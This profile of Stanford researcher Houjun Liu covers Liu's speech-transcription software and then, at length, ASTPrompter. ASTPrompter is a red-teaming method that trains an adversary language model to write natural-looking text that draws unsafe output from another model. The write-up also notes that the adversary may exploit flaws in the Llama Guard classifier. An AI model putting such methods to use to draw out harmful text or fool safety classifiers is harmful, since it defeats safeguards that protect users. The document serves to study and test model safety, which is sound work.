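# Houjun (Jack) Liu: from speech transcription tools to testing language models at Stanford

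## Liu's career and the testing method used in Kochenderfer's lab

Houjun Liu is a computer science researcher at Stanford University. Their published work ranges from speech transcription software to the training and testing of language models, the programs that predict and write text in chatbots and coding assistants. At Stanford they have written papers with the senior researchers Christopher Manning, who works on language processing, and Mykel Kochenderfer, who directs the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL). SISL studies decision-making under uncertainty and the safety of automated systems.

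### From The Nueva School to Stanford

Liu's earliest papers list The Nueva School in San Mateo, California, as Liu's address. In *Towards Automated Psychotherapy via Language Modeling* (Liu, April 2021), Liu trained a small model to answer messages as a psychotherapist would. Real therapy transcripts are confidential, so Liu used public answers that accredited counsellors had posted on a website, which came to 2,123 pairs of message and reply after cleaning. These were far too few to teach a model English, so film dialogue made up the other 93% or so of the training data. Human raters then scored replies without knowing whether a person or the model had written them. The model matched or beat the human-written replies in 59.7% of the test set on one measure and 67.1% on the other. The test was modest, since raters scored only 134 pairs, some of them from films rather than counselling, and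 each reply answered a single message without taking earlier ones into account. Liu wrote that the model could not entirely replace therapists.

Liu's next paper, *Encrypted, Anonymized System for Protected Health Information Verification* (2022), proposed a way to check COVID-19 test and vaccination records without a central database. A person who wants to prove a test result encrypts the lab report so that only one "validator" and four "attestors" can read it. The system draws these five at random, favoring those who have put down larger deposits. They read the report and judge the claim. A validator whose judgment the attestors reject loses the deposit.

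The obvious weakness is a panel with a dishonest majority. If one checker in ten is dishonest and the deposits have no effect, a panel of five has about a 0.9% chance of including three or more dishonest members. This fits Liu's own estimate of under 1% for networks of more than 923 participants. Liu wrote a reference implementation but did not report a trial with real users.

*Automation of Language Sample Analysis* (Liu, MacWhinney and colleagues, June 2023), Liu's first paper with outside co-authors, described Batchalign, software that turns recordings of speech into annotated transcripts. Brian MacWhinney, of Carnegie Mellon University, leads TalkBank, a shared collection of spoken-language recordings and transcripts. Liu continued this work into 2024; the *Houjun Liu* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, shows updates to three TalkBank models that February and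 March. Outside academic work, Product Hunt's *Houjun Liu* page lists Liu as a maker of Condution, an open-source task manager from February 2021, and Simon, a Python library for searching documents by meaning, from September 2023.

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which lists Liu's affiliation as Stanford, describes a search for ordinary-looking text that leads a language model to write something unsafe. Liu then wrote two papers with Manning. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) tests dropout, a common training technique, and *Thoughtbubbles* (Liu, Murty and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model design that spends extra computation on difficult words. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that detects failures in two-armed robots. *SecureForge*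 (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reduces security flaws in AI-written code, and is the only one of these papers with both Kochenderfer and Manning as co-authors.

| Date | Paper | Liu's affiliation | Co-authors | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Liu, *Towards Automated Psychotherapy* | The Nueva School | None | Preprint |
| May 2022 | Liu, *Encrypted, Anonymized System* | The Nueva School | None | Preprint |
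| June 2023 | Liu and colleagues, *Automation of Language Sample Analysis* | The Nueva School | MacWhinney, Fromm, Lanzi | *Journal of Speech, Language, and Hearing Research* |
| July 2024 | Hardy and colleagues, *ASTPrompter* | Stanford | Hardy, Griffith, Lange, Eddy, Kochenderfer | Findings of EMNLP 2025 |
| May 2025 | Liu and colleagues, *Drop Dropout* | Stanford | Bauer, Manning | Findings of ACL 2025 |
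| October 2025 | Liu and colleagues, *Thoughtbubbles* | Stanford | Murty, Manning, Csordás | Preprint |
| March 2026 | Ward and colleagues, *Foundational World Models* | Stanford | Ward, Ho, Feldman, Vincent, Kruse, Cheong, Eddy, Kochenderfer, Schwager | Preprint |
| May 2026 | Einstein and colleagues, *SecureForge* | Stanford | Einstein, Eddy, John Yang, Baumann, Manning, Kochenderfer, Diyi Yang | Preprint |

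ACL and EMNLP are conferences on language processing, and their "Findings" volumes collect papers accepted outside the main programme. The ACL Anthology, the field's archive, lists both conference papers on Houjun Liu's author page. It credits Allie Griffith as an author of ASTPrompter, in addition to the five people on the preprint.

Liu signs all eight papers as Houjun Liu, and the name Jack does not appear in the bylines or on the public profiles. The bylines give no degree programme, date of arrival at Stanford or laboratory post. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Stanford's CURIS program partly supported Liu during the dropout work, but they do not state Liu's position. SecureForge's code is in SISL's public repository, and Thoughtbubbles' code is in that of Stanford's language-processing group. Liu plainly works with both groups, but no source establishes whether Liu is a formal member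 of either.

### Kochenderfer and SISL

Before he joined Stanford and began working on language models, Kochenderfer worked on aircraft collision avoidance at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. According to Stanford University, his early work at the laboratory led to ACAS X, a programme to develop onboard systems that warn pilots of an impending collision. Such systems are hard to design because the other aircraft's exact position and its pilot's next move are uncertain. A late warning can be fatal, but pilots learn to ignore a system that gives too many warnings.

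He joined the Stanford faculty in 2013, according to a biography published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2015). By then SISL was studying the same problem in general form, namely how to compute good decisions when information is incomplete and the situation keeps changing. Its main applications were air traffic control and unmanned aircraft. Duncan Eddy, who shares three papers with Liu, has a similar background. *Optimal Search for Finding Satellites Post-Launch* (Schreiber, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Eddy as a staff research fellow in SISL and executive director of Stanford's Center for AI Safety who previously ran satellite operations at Capella Space and Amazon.

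The laboratory now also works on language models. The Schmidt Sciences page *Mykel Kochenderfer* lists a project in its AI Safety Science programme in which Kochenderfer is developing an automated way to evaluate these models' safety.

### Adaptive stress testing

Good collision-avoidance systems are hard to test because they rarely fail. If a system fails once in a million simulated flights, a tester who simulates flights at random will need about a million flights to see one failure. Searching for any failure at all is easier, but it can turn up failures that teach engineers little, since almost every system fails if all its sensors die at once in a hurricane.

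Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the failures most likely to occur. Hardy and colleagues describe it as common in autonomous driving and robotics.

The method starts with a simulator that contains the system being tested. For collision avoidance, the simulator might contain two aircraft on converging courses. The tester defines failure, for example as the aircraft passing within 150 metres of each other, and lists possible disturbances, such as gusts, radar errors or an unexpected turn by the other pilot. The tester must also assign each disturbance a probability.

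A second program, the adversary, then chooses the disturbances. At each time step, it takes in the current state of the simulation and picks a disturbance, the system under test responds, and the simulation moves to a new state. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The adversary improves through reinforcement learning, in which it plays out many runs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the choices that led to higher rewards.

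The method depends mostly on its reward, which has three parts in Hardy and colleagues' version. A run that reaches a failure earns a fixed bonus. A second term measures how close the simulation has come to failure, which helps guide the search before it has found one. The third adds the logarithm of each disturbance's probability in the current state, which is zero for a certain event and more negative for rarer ones.

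Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reflects how likely the whole chain of events is. Suppose one failure needs two independent disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1, and another needs a single disturbance with a probability of 0.001. The two disturbances occur together with a probability of 0.01. Ignoring the uneventful steps in between, their logarithms add up to −4.6, compared with −6.9 for the single disturbance. The first failure is ten times as likely and both earn the same bonus, so the search ranks the first higher.

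The two disturbances may not be independent, since a storm that brings gusts may also upset the radar. If the second has a probability of 0.5 once the first has happened, the pair has a probability of 0.05 rather than 0.01. If the first instead makes the second much rarer, with a probability below 0.01, the single disturbance becomes the more likely route to failure. The reward therefore uses the probability of each disturbance given the current state, not a fixed one.

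The bonus must also be large enough to make a failure score higher than a quiet flight, in which only near-certain things happen and the score is close to zero. With a bonus of 3, the two-disturbance failure would score 3 − 4.6 = −1.6, so the adversary would score higher by causing no trouble. With a bonus of 100, the same failure scores 95.4.

Faults in the simulator carry over into AST's results. If the tester underestimates how often the radar errs, the search will rank radar failures too low, and nothing in the output will show the mistake. Finding no failures does not prove that the system is safe. The results also do not give a failure rate, because the adversary steers the simulation towards failures and so produces a very unrepresentative set of flights.

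### Language models, red-teaming and perplexity

Applying this method to text instead of aircraft requires a counterpart to the probability of a gust, which a language model provides. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "the cat sat on the", "mat" might get 0.25 and "parliament" almost zero. To write, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

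Models acquire these probabilities mainly in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers run the model on a huge amount of text and gradually adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually comes next becomes more probable. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Much of the pretraining text comes from the internet and includes abuse, so a model can produce harmful text even when nobody is trying to provoke it, as Hardy and colleagues point out.

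Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make an AI system behave badly, so that developers can measure the faults and fix them. In the older form, people write or collect troublesome prompts and try them on the model. Automated versions use a program instead, such as one that swaps tokens in a prompt one after another and keeps the changes that make the reply worse. These programs often produce strings that no ordinary user would type. Such strings are a poor guide to what will go wrong in everyday use, but they still matter for defending against a determined attacker, who can paste in gibberish. Hardy and colleagues grant that methods that don't account for a prompt's likelihood may be useful for finding worst cases.

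Perplexity puts a number on the difference. It measures how surprising a text is to a particular model. If the model assigns the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, each one given the tokens before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n) = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

Four tokens with a probability of 0.25 each give a perplexity of 4, meaning the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Four tokens at 0.01 each give a perplexity of 100. One odd word in an otherwise ordinary phrase raises perplexity less. For example, three tokens at 0.25 and one at 0.01 give about 9.

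The formula sums logarithms in the same way AST does to score a chain of disturbances, but it also divides by n, which changes the meaning somewhat. Eight tokens at 0.25 each have a joint probability of about 0.000015, against 0.004 for four such tokens, yet both texts have a perplexity of 4. Without the division, any long text would look improbable next to a short one. Perplexity therefore measures how natural a text is token by token, which is not quite the same as how often the text will occur.

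Perplexity also depends on which model's probabilities go into the formula. A clause from a contract may have low perplexity under a model trained on legal documents and very high perplexity under one trained on chat. Users also do not necessarily write the way a model does, so a low-perplexity prompt is only probably the sort of thing they will type.

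## Batchalign: automating the transcription of speech for research

Clinicians and language researchers record people talking freely because conversation shows things that a vocabulary test does not, such as how long a child's sentences are or how often a person with dementia stops to look for a word. Somebody has to transcribe the recordings before they can measure any of this. *Automation of Language Sample Analysis*, by Liu and colleagues, cites an average of about 11 hours to transcribe one hour of ordinary speech. Clinical recordings can take much longer, because the transcriber may also have to mark pauses, repetitions and mispronunciations. *Morphosyntactic Analysis for CHILDES* (Liu and MacWhinney, 2024) gives a range of 10 to 16 hours.

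TalkBank lets researchers share the results of that work. It holds 15 databases on subjects such as aphasia, stuttering and dementia, and more than 12,000 articles have used its data and programs, according to MacWhinney (2025) in *Understanding Language Through TalkBank*. Its child-language collection, the Child Language Data Exchange System (CHILDES), covers children from infancy to age six in 47 languages.

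All of these databases use one transcript format, CHAT. Each utterance in a CHAT file has its own line, which starts with a code for the speaker, and lines beneath it can hold the timing and grammar of every word. Because every file has the same layout, one program can count pauses or verb endings across the whole archive. In the past, every contributor had to produce these files by hand.

Liu, then at The Nueva School, worked on the problem with MacWhinney's group in the summer of 2022. In *update*, a mailing-list message, MacWhinney (2023) describes the result as a Python script that applied two existing tools to TalkBank's recordings: the commercial speech recogniser Rev AI and the Montreal Forced Aligner, which matches words to sound. In an early note, TalkBank credits the pipeline to Liu and Leonid Spektor and says it ran only on Macs.

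### From sound to annotated transcript

Liu and MacWhinney wrote the 2023 paper with Davida Fromm of Carnegie Mellon and Alyssa Lanzi of the University of Delaware. The paper divides Batchalign's work into seven stages. The table shows an interviewer's question at each stage. The paper prints this question only at the time-alignment stage, so the other entries come from applying the paper's rules to the same words.

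| Stage | Input | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Audio | Words with rough times, grouped by numbered speaker | "um how do you think your speech is these days" |
| Division into utterances | Unbroken run of words | Separate utterances with end punctuation | A question mark after "days" |
| Automatic correction | Utterances | Standard spellings, with marks on hesitations and repeats | "um" becomes "&-um" |
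| Speaker labelling, by a person | Speaker numbers | Speaker roles | "Speaker0" becomes "INV", for investigator |
| Time alignment | Audio and draft transcript | Start and end time of each word | "speech" runs from 52.864 to 53.434 seconds |
| Human checking | Audio and timed draft | Corrected transcript | A person replays the line and fixes any mistakes |
| Grammatical annotation | Corrected transcript | Word classes and links between words | "speech" is a noun, and "your" attaches to it |

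Most commercial speech recognisers delete "um", "you know" and repeated words, which researchers studying fluency need. Some also turn spoken numbers into digits. Liu and colleagues considered seven other systems and chose Rev AI partly because users can switch off both kinds of changes.

Liu and colleagues had to build the utterance divider themselves. Ordinary punctuation software would leave "they get their father and the father climbs up the tree" as one sentence, whereas CHAT's rules break it before "and". They therefore further trained BERT, an existing language model, on 1.6 million words of conversation from the University of Michigan that people had divided by CHAT's rules. For each piece of a word, the model predicts whether a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark, comma or nothing should follow. A standard sentence splitter then cuts the text at the predicted marks.

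To align the transcript with the audio, the software converts each word into its likely speech sounds and searches the recording for them. The aligner performs badly on stretches longer than a minute or two, so Batchalign first uses the recogniser's rough times to cut the recording into short pieces.

The last stage in the 2023 version used TalkBank's older grammar programs. Once a transcript's grammar is marked, a computer can calculate standard clinical scores in under a minute, a job that can take a trained person up to an hour.

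### Accuracy and speed

Liu and colleagues tested the pipeline on just over ten hours of Zoom interviews with 38 people who had mild cognitive impairment and 21 healthy people of similar age and education. The participants described pictures, retold *Cinderella* and explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the total number of words. It was 2.4% for the healthy group and 3.6% for the impaired group, although the second figure is 3.4% in the abstract. These rates are low, but they are based on a random 1% of the words. The healthy group's sample had roughly 204 words and about five errors, and the impaired group's had roughly 264 words and nine or ten errors. With so few errors, the true rates could easily be half as high or nearly twice as high.

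The paper reports how well Batchalign divides speech into utterances as an F1 score, which combines the share of the program's boundaries that are right with the share of real boundaries it finds. Batchalign scored 86.9% on the impaired speakers and 85.1% on the healthy ones. Four other systems had scored 83.9% to 85.2% on TED talks, and the one earlier study of clinical speech had reported 43% to 51%. The test somewhat favored Batchalign because people had made the reference transcripts by correcting its output, so any doubtful boundary they left alone counted as correct.

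To check the timings, human annotators listened to the snippet of sound that the aligner had assigned to each of 772 words. The snippet contained all or most of the right word 93.7% of the time for healthy speakers and 85.2% for impaired speakers (83% in the paper's abstract). The rate was lowest for one-syllable words from impaired speakers, at 78.7%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the output is "superior to that typically generated by human transcribers". Their experiment does not support this as a claim about accuracy, because nobody transcribed the same recordings from scratch for comparison. They argue that the usual statistic for agreement between raters does not suit transcripts. But word error rate would have worked: two people could have transcribed the same sample, and the researchers could have scored both them and Batchalign against a carefully checked version. Batchalign does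 have advantages over human transcribers. It supplies a start and end time for every word, which hand transcripts seldom include, and its accuracy is easier to measure and reproduce than that of a person, whose alertness varies from day to day.

The evidence for a time saving is stronger. A 30-minute recording needs about 7 minutes of processing, including 3 for a person to label the speakers, and then 60 to 90 minutes of human correction. The total is 2.2 to 3.2 times the length of the recording. MacWhinney gives a figure of about four times, without listing the steps it covers. It almost certainly includes the human correction, since the earlier steps take less than a quarter of the recording's length.

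How much time this saves depends on how long manual transcription is assumed to take. Liu and colleagues compare their result with about ten hours of manual work for half an hour of audio, or 20 times the recording length. That is slower than any of the general estimates above, though clinical coding may explain the gap. MacWhinney's figure means a saving of about 64% compared with the 11-to-1 average and 75% compared with 16 to 1, which is the most that the paper's abstract claims.

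Liu and colleagues recommended the tool mainly for conversations between two English-speaking adults without marked speech-sound problems. Background noise, overlapping voices and the speech of very young children cause trouble. Some research projects could not use Rev AI because privacy rules barred them from sending recordings to an outside company.

### Comparing children's grammar across languages

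A transcript of words alone does not show whether a two-year-old has begun to mark the past tense. CHILDES had long relied on MOR, a tagger built from hand-written rules, for that information. MOR worked well for English. MacWhinney reports 98% accuracy on adult speech and 97% on children's in *Morphosyntactic Analysis of the CHILDES and TalkBank Corpora*. But each new language needed its own rules, and few people knew how to write them.

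Liu, by then at Stanford, wrote a second version of the software, Batchalign2, that could use a different scheme, Universal Dependencies (UD). MacWhinney applied it to the CHILDES collections, according to the paper's authorship statement. UD gives every language the same inventory of word classes, grammatical features and relations. In a UD analysis, one word is the root of the sentence, and every other word has a labeled link to the word it depends on. In a mother's remark from CHILDES, "but you don't have a brown one", the root is "have". "You" links to it as subject and "one" as object, while "brown" links to "one" as a modifier.

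The shared labels let researchers compare languages. Norwegian normally puts the object after the verb and Korean puts it before, but the object has the same label in both, so one search finds it in either language. Researchers can also follow how children acquire tense marking in many languages without inventing a new coding system for each.

Batchalign2 gets its UD labels from Stanza, a Stanford language toolkit whose creators include Christopher Manning, later Liu's co-author. Stanza's models were trained on standard spelling, so the CHILDES team had to change forms such as "singin'" to "singin(g)" before running the analysis. Stanza also split the French word *aujourd'hui* ("today") into *au jour* and a leftover piece that it could not label, so Batchalign2 includes a list of words not to split.

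Liu and MacWhinney report full or partial results for 27 languages:

- **Germanic:** Afrikaans, Danish, Dutch, English, German, Icelandic, Norwegian and Swedish
- **Romance:** Catalan, French, Italian, Portuguese, Romanian and Spanish
- **Slavic:** Croatian, Czech, Polish, Serbian and Slovenian
- **Celtic:** Irish and Welsh
- **Other:** Cantonese, Estonian, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin and Turkish

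Another ten languages had UD models but had not yet been analyzed. For most of these, including Arabic, Greek, Hebrew and Russian, the transcribers had used the Roman alphabet, so somebody first had to convert the text to the native script. Liu and MacWhinney call the 27 analyses first drafts that native speakers had not yet checked. In Turkish, for example, the labels do not show how a word is built up from a string of endings.

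For English, the two authors inspected the output for 7,170 words from three transcripts of one child, Sarah, and the adults around her. The only outright error they found in the word classes and features was in "o'clock". They noted only a few problems in the grammatical links, such as treating "see" as the main verb of "see this is nearly ready to fall". They judged the analysis extremely accurate but warned that it has trouble with children under three.

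Stanza did much worse in independent tests. In *UD-English-CHILDES*, Yang, Ju and colleagues (2025) compared its output with hand-corrected grammatical analyses covering 11 children, including Sarah. They counted a word as right only if Stanza linked it to the correct word with the correct label. Stanza scored 86.3% on parents' speech and 81.2% on children's. It sometimes labelled a child's "dat" as punctuation and "de" as a proper name.

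In *CAIT*, Padovani, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of score to test parsers on data from four children in that collection. Stanza got 85.2%, while a parser they had trained on conversations between children and adults got 92.5%. Many of Stanza's mistakes came from habits of speech that are rare in writing. In a bare list like "purple blue green", it usually treated the last word as the head and the others as its modifiers. It also made mistakes with restarts and with names that speakers use to get someone's attention.

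At 85% accuracy, about one word in seven has a wrong link or label. That would be roughly a thousand errors in Liu and MacWhinney's sample, but they noted only a handful. Differences in method may explain some of this gap. Both outside teams ran Stanza without Batchalign2's corrections, and their scoring penalised departures from one fixed set of conventions, even those a reader might well accept. But Liu and MacWhinney checked finished analyses by eye, which makes plausible mistakes easy to miss. The independent scores are safer to rely on, particularly for children's own speech, and a researcher whose result depends on rare constructions should check the labels by hand.

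### How TalkBank uses Batchalign now

In 2025, MacWhinney described using Batchalign2 to produce new transcripts, label their grammar, and link old transcripts to their recordings. CHILDES now labels its English transcripts with UD but also keeps a version with MOR labels because several clinical scoring programs still depend on them.

To link an old transcript to its recording, researchers used to play the whole recording and press the space bar at the end of each utterance. Batchalign2 runs speech recognition to get a rough transcript with times attached. It lines this up with the human transcript in the way that needs the fewest edits, then copies the times across. If the recogniser garbles an utterance, the times of its neighbours still show roughly where it belongs. Batchalign2 then uses Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to find the most likely position of each word. MacWhinney writes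 that the method works almost perfectly when the utterances are in the right order, but gives no score.

Whisper also solves the privacy problem for new transcripts, since it can run on the researcher's own computer. Rev AI costs two cents a minute but, in the languages it covers, is a little more accurate than Whisper and better at keeping repetitions. Its word error rate ranges from 1% on well-recorded talks and interviews to 20% on poorer recordings of people who stutter.

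People still have to mark revisions, word fragments and remarks that fall outside the task, according to the checklist in TalkBank's *BA2 cleanup*. Recordings of families who switch between languages were harder to handle. When a researcher asked about such recordings in May 2024, MacWhinney (2024), in *question about batchalign2*, replied "Not yet, I am afraid" and quoted Liu, who called recognition of mixed-language speech "an active and unstable area of research".

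## ASTPrompter and the search for likely failures

Automated red-teaming programs rewarded only for success tend to find unnatural prompts. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found that such prompts consist mainly of punctuation and nouns that are rare in training data. They could also distinguish these prompts from natural language using the model's internal activity. Developers can try to block such prompts by filtering out high-perplexity text.

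Hardy and colleagues argue that this approach misses an important class of failures. Low-perplexity prompts pass the filter, and they are more likely to come up when nobody is attacking the model. They may also make better training material. Earlier research found that models learn more effectively from low-perplexity text in pretraining, so the researchers reason that examples of what not to write should have low perplexity too. A tester could run an ordinary attack and discard the unnatural prompts, but this is inefficient. ASTPrompter instead rewards likely text during the search.

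### How the search works

Each part of adaptive stress testing has a counterpart in text.

| Part of the method | Aircraft example | ASTPrompter |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Collision-avoidance system | The defender, a language model that stays fixed |
| State | Positions and speeds of the aircraft | All the text so far |
| Disturbance | A gust or radar error | A passage from a second language model, the adversary |
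| Failure | The aircraft pass too close together | Text that a safety classifier rates as unsafe |
| Likelihood | The tester's estimate of how probable the gust is | The probability that the defender gives the passage |

The difference in the last row makes text easier to work with than aircraft, because a language model can assign a probability to any passage. A passage therefore counts as "likely" if the defender would be likely to write it.

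The two models extend a single text instead of exchanging questions and answers like a user and a chatbot. Starting from a harmless Reddit comment, the adversary adds a passage, the defender continues from there, and they repeat this for up to three rounds. The adversary's passage is a "prompt" only in the sense that the defender reads it before writing.

The reward for each passage has three parts. The first is the classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the defender's reply is unsafe. The second is a similar score for the adversary's passage and the reply together, because two texts that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination. The third is the average log probability of the passage's tokens, which is the negative logarithm of its perplexity. The tester chooses how much each part counts.

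Suppose one passage leads to a reply with an unsafe score of 0.9 but has a perplexity of 100, while another scores 0.6 with a perplexity of 20. The natural logarithms of the perplexities are about 4.6 and 3.0. Leaving out the combined score, a weight of 0.1 on likelihood gives the first passage 0.9 − 0.46 = 0.44 and the second 0.6 − 0.30 = 0.30, so the more harmful passage wins. With a weight of 0.3 the totals are −0.48 and −0.30, and the more natural passage wins. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

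The adversary learns from pairs of passages. At each point it writes two, the defender continues both, and the reward determines which is better. Training then makes the adversary more likely to write passages like the better one. Both continued texts become starting points for the next round, so three rounds give one, two and then four comparisons, or seven in all.

The training method, Identity Preference Optimization, also limits how far the adversary can drift from its starting model, which helps it keep writing fluent English. The adversary writes new passages throughout training instead of relying on a fixed collection of examples, so the researchers did not need to know in advance which prompts work, and the adversary could learn from the defender's responses as its attacks improved.

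### The early version and GPT-2

The first preprint, from July 2024, lists Amelia Hardy and Liu as joint first authors. An early version tested ASTPrompter on GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2 XL. OpenAI had released both models in 2019, and they were already far behind the leading ones. The tests looked for "toxic" text, such as abuse and profanity. The results for GPT-2 are below, with perplexities converted from the average logarithms that Hardy and colleagues report.

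| Source of the prompts | Typical perplexity | Toxic replies | Toxic prompt and reply together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 22 | 33.3% | 85.9% |
| GPT-2 without extra training | 22 | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-2 trained on prompts known to draw toxic text | 57 | 11.4% | 26.8% |
| People trying to provoke a chatbot | 85 | 4.3% | 11.5% |
| ASTPrompter with no reward for likelihood | 53 | 74.9% | 93.4% |

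ASTPrompter drew toxic replies about 12 times as often as GPT-2's ordinary writing did, at almost the same perplexity. Without the requirement to write natural text (last row), the success rate more than doubled, but the adversary's writing soon turned into lists of sexual terms and swear words.

In another experiment, Hardy and colleagues removed the reward for the combined score of the prompt and reply. Toxic replies fell to 4.5%, barely more than without training. The researchers say this is because toxic replies were so rare at the start that the adversary seldom found one to learn from. The combined score gave it something easier to improve, much as the measure of closeness to failure does in aircraft testing.

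But the adversary could also raise the combined score by being toxic itself. The prompt and reply together were toxic in 85.9% of cases and the reply alone in 33.3%, so in more than half of all cases the pair counted as toxic even though the reply did not. According to the early version, its adversary generally used toxic input to get toxic output. A perplexity filter would miss such prompts, but an ordinary abuse filter would catch many.

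The adversary also needed to be large enough to learn which text had a high probability under the defender model. A GPT-2 adversary did not fully learn this for GPT-2 XL. When GPT-2 XL was both adversary and defender, typical perplexity fell from about 35 to 3.4, but the share of toxic replies also fell, from 43.7% to 26%.

Hardy and colleagues published the final version in the Findings of EMNLP in November 2025. It replaces "toxic" with "unsafe", a broader category based on the list of harms used by Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. It also uses larger models, adds a comparison with a competing automated method and places more emphasis on pretraining. Because both the definition of failure and the models changed, the two versions' success rates are not comparable.

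### Results of the final version

According to the abstract, ASTPrompter's success rate was 5.1 times higher on "Llama-8.1B", with inputs 2.1 times as likely. No Llama model has that name. The experiments used Llama-3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The defender was a copy that the researchers had given no further safety training, and a second copy served as the adversary.

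The starting comments came from a collection of 3,103 Reddit samples. Hardy and colleagues kept 30% of these for testing and removed any comment that Llama Guard considered more likely than not to be unsafe, so that the adversary could not take credit for a harmful opening. They compared ASTPrompter with four other sources of prompts:

- An untrained copy of Llama-3.1 8B
- A copy trained on part of RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of prompts for testing whether models produce toxic text
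- Prompts that people had written to provoke a chatbot
- AdvPrompter, an automated method that trains an attacking model on its own successful prompts

ASTPrompter succeeded 39.0% of the time, compared with 7.4% for the copy trained on RealToxicityPrompts, a ratio of about 5.3. This is close to the 5.1 in the abstract and the 5.2 elsewhere in the paper. The likelihood figure of 2.1, however, fits only the comparison with AdvPrompter. The abstract's sentence combines results from two comparisons, so it does not show that ASTPrompter beat either system by both margins.

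The figure of 2.1 does not measure how much more often a prompt will occur, because Hardy and colleagues define likelihood as the inverse of perplexity, which is an average per token. If every token in a ten-token prompt were 2.1 times as probable, the whole prompt would be about 1,700 times as probable.

Hardy and colleagues then trained adversaries against Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B and the much smaller TinyLlama, and tested whether each one's attacks also worked on models it had not trained against. This matters because a tester who cannot obtain the target model's probabilities has to train on a substitute. Across the four models, ASTPrompter's prompts led to unsafe text in 22% to 75.8% of cases, even though the text began with a harmless comment.

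The researchers could get more successful prompts or more natural ones by changing the weight on likelihood. Among the best results, improving one measure meant giving up some of the other. A tester can therefore train one adversary to look for the worst behavior and another to look for failures in ordinary-looking text.

Low-perplexity prompts succeeded more often than high-perplexity ones, yet training for success alone raised perplexity. Both can be true if most high-perplexity prompts fail but a few work extremely well. A search rewarded only for success would find those few and keep using them.

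### Limits of the argument

The hardest claim to support is that low-perplexity prompts are likely to come up in ordinary use. In the GPT-2 experiment, ASTPrompter's prompts had nearly the same perplexity as the model's own writing, but the model's own writing led to toxic replies only 2.7% of the time, so GPT-2 evidently did not often write prompts like ASTPrompter's. Many passages have a perplexity of 22 and most are harmless, but training directs the adversary towards the harmful ones. A prompt's low perplexity therefore shows that the model could plausibly write it, but does not show that the model often would.

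Text that is likely under a model is not necessarily what people type. The human-written prompts in the same experiment had a typical perplexity of 85. Their writers were trying to cause trouble, so the prompts do not represent ordinary users well, but they show that human writing can look quite different from a model's. The early version also distinguishes fluent text from text that is likely under a model. Testing the claim about ordinary use would require a comparison with real users' messages. The Reddit comments do not provide one, because they supply only the opening and the adversary writes the rest.

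This objection matters less for Hardy and colleagues' other aim, improving pretrained models. If the goal is to correct a model's own harmful behavior, it is sensible to test text that the model is likely to produce. We don't yet know whether ASTPrompter's prompts help with this, because the experiments measure attacks and do not retrain a defender on the results. The early version called the benefit unknown and suggested such an experiment as future work.

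The success rates also depend on how Llama Guard classifies text. Hardy and colleagues chose it partly because it runs on local computers, which let them score text throughout training, and they acknowledge that it ignores many factors that affect whether text is safe. They also used it both to train the adversary and to score the final test. An adversary trained this way may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, which would raise its score without making the replies more harmful. The human-written prompts were not optimized against Llama Guard, so they lacked this advantage. A second classifier or a panel of human raters could show how much of the 39.0% comes from this effect.

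Mistakes are a real possibility because much of the unsafe text from Llama-3.1 8B was implicit. In one example, the defender makes a prejudiced generalization about a religious group without slurs. Keyword filters would miss this, which is a good reason to use a classifier. Another example reads like a scene from a novel in which one character locks a door and refuses to let another leave. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model should ever write that.

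All the defenders were small by current standards, and the main tests used models that continue text, not assistants trained to refuse harmful requests. Hardy and colleagues chose this setting deliberately, but their success rates are weak evidence about commercial chatbots. Lee and Lee (2026), in *ToxiPrompt*, tested a different red-teaming method on several models trained to follow instructions. They also measured how varied the prompts were, which ASTPrompter's three measures do not cover. This omission is significant because ASTPrompter's adversaries kept returning to politics, sexual content and profanity, and an adversary that repeatedly finds the same few weaknesses can have a high success rate and still miss most of what is wrong with a model.

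The method could also help someone who wants harmful output. The early version raises this risk and proposes two responses: training models on the discovered prompts so that the models stop responding to them, and putting content warnings on the paper and code. These are the joint views of all the authors. No available source gives Liu's own reasons for taking up red-teaming or personal views on AI risk or governance.

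### ASTRA-RL and monitoring robots

The Stanford laboratory also provides a general version of the method as software. SISL's *Adaptive Stress Testing for Robust AI & Reinforcement Learning (ASTRA-RL)* describes a Python toolbox for researchers, safety teams and engineers who want to test their own language models. Users choose a model to test, a classifier to score its replies and one of three training algorithms, including ASTPrompter's. The classifiers include Llama Guard 3 and Detoxify, which detects toxic language, and users can add their own. They could train an adversary with one classifier and check its results with another.

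The toolbox includes SISL's implementation of the original ASTPrompter procedure, which lets users set the number of alternative passages and the number of rounds. SISL says automated testing is faster than manual testing once the adversary is trained. Training the adversary takes extra time, so it makes most sense for a team that will test a model many times.

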